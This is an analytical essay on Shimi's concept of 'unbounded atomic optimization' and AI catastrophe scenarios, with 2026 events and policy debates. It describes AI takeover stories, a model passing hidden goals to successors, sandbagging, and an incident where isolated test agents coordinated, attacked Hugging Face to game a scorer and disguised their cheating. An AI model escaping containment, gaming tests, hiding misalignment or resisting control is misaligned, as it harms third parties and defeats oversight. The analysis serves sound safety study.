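Two widely read works published after Shimi's post are useful tests of his definition, since he could not have shaped it around them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to human needs, and votes and consumer choices have less effect. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to regain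 it in another. This process is atomic in the same way as the production web. It is a weaker match for "optimization", because no single target set has to guide it. The person applying UAO has to interpret many institutions, each following its own incentives, as jointly pushing toward some set of states.

*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, resembles FOOM more closely. AI systems at an American company speed up AI research, and staff then find evidence that the newest system is working against them. A committee must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending, the committee continues and the AIs eventually kill humanity. In the other, it slows down, replaces the suspect system with ones that are easier to monitor, and later obtains superintelligent AI that obeys its makers.

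The process in *AI 2027* becomes atomic only after the committee meets, in one branch, because of what the committee decides. Shimi's definition allows for this if one applies it to a stretch of time instead of a whole story, but then the period before the process becomes atomic deserves most of the attention. In the slowdown ending, people still build an extremely powerful AI but avoid disaster because its goals are acceptable, so that ending also contains something close to UAO without a catastrophe.

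### Is UAO more probable than any one story?

Shimi complains that people often dismiss AI risk because they can't imagine FOOM or think it's too unlikely. In his experience, most of them accept the danger once he describes something more structural, like Critch's RAAPs. He argues that UAO is at least as likely as any single story, and probably more likely, because it covers them all.

The basic logic is sound, because if every case of A is also a case of B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose someone gives three stories probabilities of 5%, 4% and 3%. The chance that at least one comes true is 12% if no two can happen together, about 11.5% if they are independent (1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97), and 5% if the less likely stories only happen alongside the most likely one. If all three involve UAO, the probability of UAO is at least the chance that one of them comes true, and routes nobody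 has described could raise it further.

Christiano makes a compatible point when he writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, so a low probability for one detailed story is poor evidence that the whole category is safe. Even a convincing argument against FOOM, for example, doesn't address the failures Critch describes.

But the argument requires every story to imply UAO, and Hubinger's does so only if the reader adds a deceptive first system and a great deal of power. If the 3% story in the example does not involve UAO, the range for the remaining two falls to between 5% and 9%. Critch's post also contains a catastrophe that does not fit. Two countries build systems to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically against an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The war may well be too fast to interrupt, but nothing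 in it has unknown strength, because the arsenals are finite and countable and the damage comes from ordinary weapons in sufficient numbers. Shimi's phrase "almost any" allows for this exception.

UAO is also not the same as catastrophe, as Shimi acknowledges by adding conditions on the proxy. Yudkowsky likewise wrote that FOOM is neither inevitably good nor necessarily bad. He uses three more claims to get from an intelligence explosion to a disaster: that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal, that human values are too complex to capture in a simple instruction, and that most goals give an AI reason to acquire resources. Critch also needs a further assumption, because a company whose AI really served people could automate just as thoroughly as its rivals. Competition alone therefore doesn't explain why the production web comes to threaten human survival, so Critch gives the firms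 opaque objectives that developers tuned for productivity.

If UAO has a probability of 20% and leads to catastrophe half the time, then the probability of catastrophe through UAO is 10%. No single catastrophic story that involves UAO can be more likely than that. It would be a mistake to argue that UAO is 20% likely and then treat 20% as the probability of catastrophe.

Shimi says that new scenarios strengthen arguments based on UAO, because each offers another way for it to happen. A new story should raise someone's estimate only if it describes a route they had overlooked. Anyone who already allowed for unknown routes should move some of that probability to the new story and keep the total the same. The allowance can be large. In a 2021 survey, leading researchers in AI safety and governance assigned only about half of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI to the classic single-superintelligence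 scenario and the two parts of Christiano's story combined.

All of the stories also require AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in at least some important respects, so evidence against that would make every story less probable. Comparing UAO with single stories therefore does little to settle how probable it is. Any broader category is more probable than the single stories it covers, and "something goes badly wrong with AI" is more probable than UAO. Shimi draws the more useful conclusion that people should estimate the probability of UAO directly, across all the ways it might come about.

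### Fast and slow atomicity

Direct estimates require a clear idea of what counts as atomic, and the slow stories make that difficult. Shimi's answer to Flint is that societies, companies and habits change slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Yet Critch's main story and the first part of Christiano's also unfold over years, and people in both see that something is wrong but still can't stop it.

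Christiano's story may be less of an exception than it looks. He said in the discussion under his post that the slow period could seem quite brief to an onlooker, since he expected dangerous AI to arrive shortly before progress became extremely fast. This qualification doesn't apply to Critch's main version. Critch told readers not to focus on speed, and he wrote the fast and slow versions to show the same process at work in both.

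"Atomic" therefore covers two situations. In FOOM, people don't have enough time to respond. In the production web they have plenty of time, but anyone who acts alone loses to competitors, and acting together means giving up goods that everyone has come to rely on. Shimi's cathedral builders didn't face this competition, since no rival gained by leaving a crack unrepaired.

One way to join the two is to call a process atomic if people need longer to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out than they have before the damage becomes irreversible. FOOM shortens the time they have, perhaps to days, weeks or months, the range that *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives for the typical scenario. The production web may leave them ten years, but agreement might take twenty or never come. This definition keeps Shimi's single concept and removes the contradiction with his answer to Flint.

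It also changes the answer to Flint. An economy can be atomic without any AI if enough people profit from a harmful practice and nobody can make them stop. AI would then differ from such an economy mainly in the unbounded strength of the process and in how quickly it could push people out of the decisions. Shimi could accept this, because he treated the combination of strength and atomicity as the difference, but he could no longer count societies as safe because they are slow.

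The two situations also call for different remedies. Requiring developers to wait between systems gives people more time, which helps against FOOM. In the production web, more time alone would leave every firm with the same reasons to automate. Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and getting firms to deal with one another more cooperatively, alongside work on the goals of the individual systems. Shimi mentions the hope that AI might improve slowly enough for people to adapt and so "break atomicity", but calls it closer to wishful thinking than to an argument. Critch's story gives a better reason to doubt it than any Shimi offers there, because people in it watch the danger grow for years and the extra time doesn't help them.

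The word "atomic" could end up fitting any story that ends badly, because people failed to prevent the outcome in all of them, and a reader can look back and call the process uninterruptible. UAO does exclude some cases, including Critch's accidental war and the gradual growth that Hanson expected, provided people can still change course. But to exclude cases reliably, someone has to judge atomicity before knowing the ending, by saying who would have to act, how soon, and what they would lose by acting. Critch gives that information for the production web, where governments would have to act and doing so would mean a civil war. In *AI 2027*, a single committee has to act, and it would lose some of its lead over China by doing so.

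## Responses and use since July 2022

The post drew little public discussion. On LessWrong it has 75 points from readers' votes and three comments, one by Shimi. Shimi thanked fifteen people for discussing the idea privately or commenting on drafts, including Flint, Wentworth, Byrnes, Shah and Hubinger, who would otherwise have been likely to comment on the post.

One reader found the concept useful but disliked the word "atomic". People kept asking what it meant, and the answer was always "uninterruptible", so the reader began saying "unbounded, uninterruptible optimization" instead.

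The other reader objected to Shimi's account of MIRI's early research. In his map of research approaches, Shimi had written that the researchers assumed a hand-written program just good enough to improve itself and set off an intelligence explosion. The reader replied that researchers in agent foundations, the field to which this work belongs, assume nothing about how anyone will build the first advanced AI and look for concepts that help people think about agents of any kind. Shimi thanked the reader for exposing a weakness in his description and said he could be wrong, but he still suspected that FOOM had influenced which questions researchers asked.

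Both may be right, because a scenario can inspire a theorem without being one of its premises. The objection weakens the map but doesn't affect the definition of UAO. The map is supposed to derive each research program by adding assumptions to UAO, and this program apparently doesn't need the assumption Shimi attributed to it.

### Refine

Shimi also taught the idea at Refine, the research incubator he ran at Conjecture. Refine was meant to produce researchers with their own radically different agendas, like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) scored the first cohort zero out of five on this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

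The program had consisted mostly of discussions of UAO and epistemological vigilance, along with feedback on participants' ideas. Shimi thought he should have done more to help participants build a detailed model of alignment. He would have added explicit exercises, an early effort to find holes in existing models, and a broad overview of current research. He believed that all five participants had a deep model of the problem by the end, but that they would have developed it sooner in a better program. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

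Refine is the closest thing to a test of Shimi's hope that researchers could use UAO to generate new directions. The result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about UAO because there were only five participants and no comparison group, and Shimi found other causes for the poor result. He had advertised mainly on effective altruism and rationalist sites, so his applicants were rather uniform and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people ready to do independent research. Conjecture planned no further cohorts, partly because another training program, SERI MATS, was already producing researchers of this kind successfully.

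### Optimization with a limit

Jeremy Gillen, a participant in SERI MATS, began a technical proposal in early 2023 from almost the same description of the danger. He wrote that powerful agents are dangerous if they do "unbounded uninterruptible optimization", which is nearly the same phrase the LessWrong commenter preferred. Gillen's text mentions neither Shimi nor UAO, so the connection is uncertain, but his mentor, Wentworth, had discussed UAO with Shimi before the post came out.

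Gillen worries that a proxy can work well in ordinary cases and fail in extreme ones. If an agent ranks a thousand plans by an imperfect estimate of their value, the top plan probably ranks first partly because its estimate is too high. A wider search will turn up plans with even larger errors. Gillen wants an agent that optimizes less when it knows less about what people value.

His main tool is an existing idea called a quantilizer. It takes a baseline range of plans, such as those a person might follow, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of those plans. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

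This procedure limits the agent's expected harm. Plans in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely as in the baseline, and all other plans become impossible. Let p(x) be the baseline probability of plan x, and let c(x) be the harm it does, which cannot be negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of p(x)c(x)/q over the top plans. Extending the sum to all plans cannot decrease it, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's.

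At q = 0.1 the limit is therefore ten times the baseline harm. If one human plan in a million would cause a catastrophe, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most 1 in 100,000. This limit holds even if nobody has described the catastrophe in advance. But the guarantee weakens as q gets smaller, and at q = 0.000001 it allows the probability of a catastrophe to be as high as 1.

Gillen proposes a way to decide how much optimization to allow. Developers can test the proxy on examples they kept out of training, which gives a limit on its average error in ordinary situations. Gillen considers every set of human values consistent with that limit and chooses the mix of plans with the best worst-case result. A more reliable proxy permits stronger optimization. In his toy examples, this mix is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the highest-ranked plans because their estimates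 are too noisy. He invented the error limits for these examples, setting them at more than ten times the actual error because published guarantees for neural networks are similarly loose. He found out late that Jessica Taylor had proved a similar result eight years earlier for a simpler kind of limit.

In Shimi's terms, Gillen bounds optimization, an option the June 2022 essay had allowed. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to intervene, because it covers plans that the agent carries out to the end. So it would hold even for an atomic process, as long as the guarantee's assumptions hold.

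Gillen admits that those assumptions are demanding. People can supply training data only about outcomes they can evaluate, and a limit on average error implies little about situations absent from the data. A trained system might pretend to optimize less strongly than it does. It might also build a successor that maximizes, although a commenter mentioned forthcoming work on quantilizing agents that avoid this. The method also makes the agent much less capable until researchers get better at teaching AI systems what people value, and Gillen expects developers to find this limit "tempting to bypass". A company whose rivals use a smaller q has a reason to reduce its own, so the technical bound depends on the coordination that Shimi thought so difficult.

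### The objection from gradual progress

Shimi acknowledges that his abstraction assumes alignment is hard, but he thought the hope that slow progress would give people time to adapt was little more than wishful thinking. By late 2025, others had given arguments for that hope.

Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, had published an argument that alignment remained unsolved. One reader replied that people could fail many times and still recover. The reader reasoned that because progress had been smooth and new models were expensive, no single model was likely to get far enough ahead to overpower everyone. Each aligned model could also help align the next, which would be weaker than its supervisor for most of its training. The reader compared this to mathematical induction, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the base case.

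Hubinger agreed that a single new model was unlikely to take over the world directly. He called the step-by-step plan the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance. But he worried about a failure that nobody notices. A misaligned model that helps design its successor could pass on its own goals, and a later, stronger system might then be the one to take over. Developers would have had many opportunities to correct the mistake without knowing there was one. The process would then be atomic because it is inscrutable, and slower progress would help only if developers used the time to learn what their systems are doing.

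The two also disagreed about whether the steps between models stay small. Hubinger argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so each step is larger than the last. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on the scale, because the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line. The length of the tasks AI can complete had been doubling at regular intervals, while overall ratings based on benchmark results had risen roughly in a straight line. Similarly, according to a further comment, computer chess hardware improved by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade while chess ratings rose by about 400 points. Neither scale measures whether people will have enough time to respond.

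By late 2026, several prominent people thought little time was left. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing very fast since about that summer. He wanted to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Christiano, who had argued in the MIRI debates that progress would be gradual and predictable, had also become much more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano considered an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. These forecasts could be wrong, but Christiano's carries some weight because he had been the best-known defender of the gradual view.

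### Atomicity in the events of 2026

Shimi named speed, inscrutability and the difficulty of coordination as the sources of atomicity, and events in 2026 include an example of each. None of the documents about these events discusses UAO, so the comparison is an interpretation that their authors might not share.

The example used for speed is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer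 worked.

The agents began exchanging messages on the evening of 8 July. They found a serious weakness in Hugging Face early on 11 July and were running their own commands on its servers that afternoon. An engineer who was watching the messages and understood them would have had hours to act. The investigators took much longer to understand them. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

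It is unclear whether anyone deliberately stopped the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to these runs ending and to a lack of useful results. They don't know why so many runs ended then, and their review didn't cover OpenAI's planned response or a later compromise of the company's own systems. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether people can interrupt such a process.

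It is better evidence about proxies. The agents' proxy was a passing score, and within hours they had a shortcut to the correct answers. Wijk and colleagues believe these answers would have passed. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. This resembles Shimi's prediction that a process will put its spare effort into making success more certain. The match is imperfect because the agents thought they would fail without the extra work.

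The evidence on inscrutability comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had missed. It also listed reasons for doubt: the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, might change suddenly as they grew, or might recognize tests more often than it thought.

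Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

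METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could still turn its models off, but the reviews raise doubts about whether it would know when to do so. For now the models are bounded by their limited abilities, which Anthropic and its competitors are working to extend.

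People in the industry describe coordination more openly than any other source of atomicity. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

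Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate. That is about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, because research continues during the delay.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. He compared the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the proposed wait would slow progress less than Amodei hoped, because researchers would keep working with an older model that is only slightly worse.

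| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |

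Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that research continues, so they can't show that a broader halt would achieve as little. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so the dispute is not only about how to get rivals to stop together. The disagreement resembles the one in Christiano's 2019 story, where well-informed people can't agree that the situation calls for stopping.
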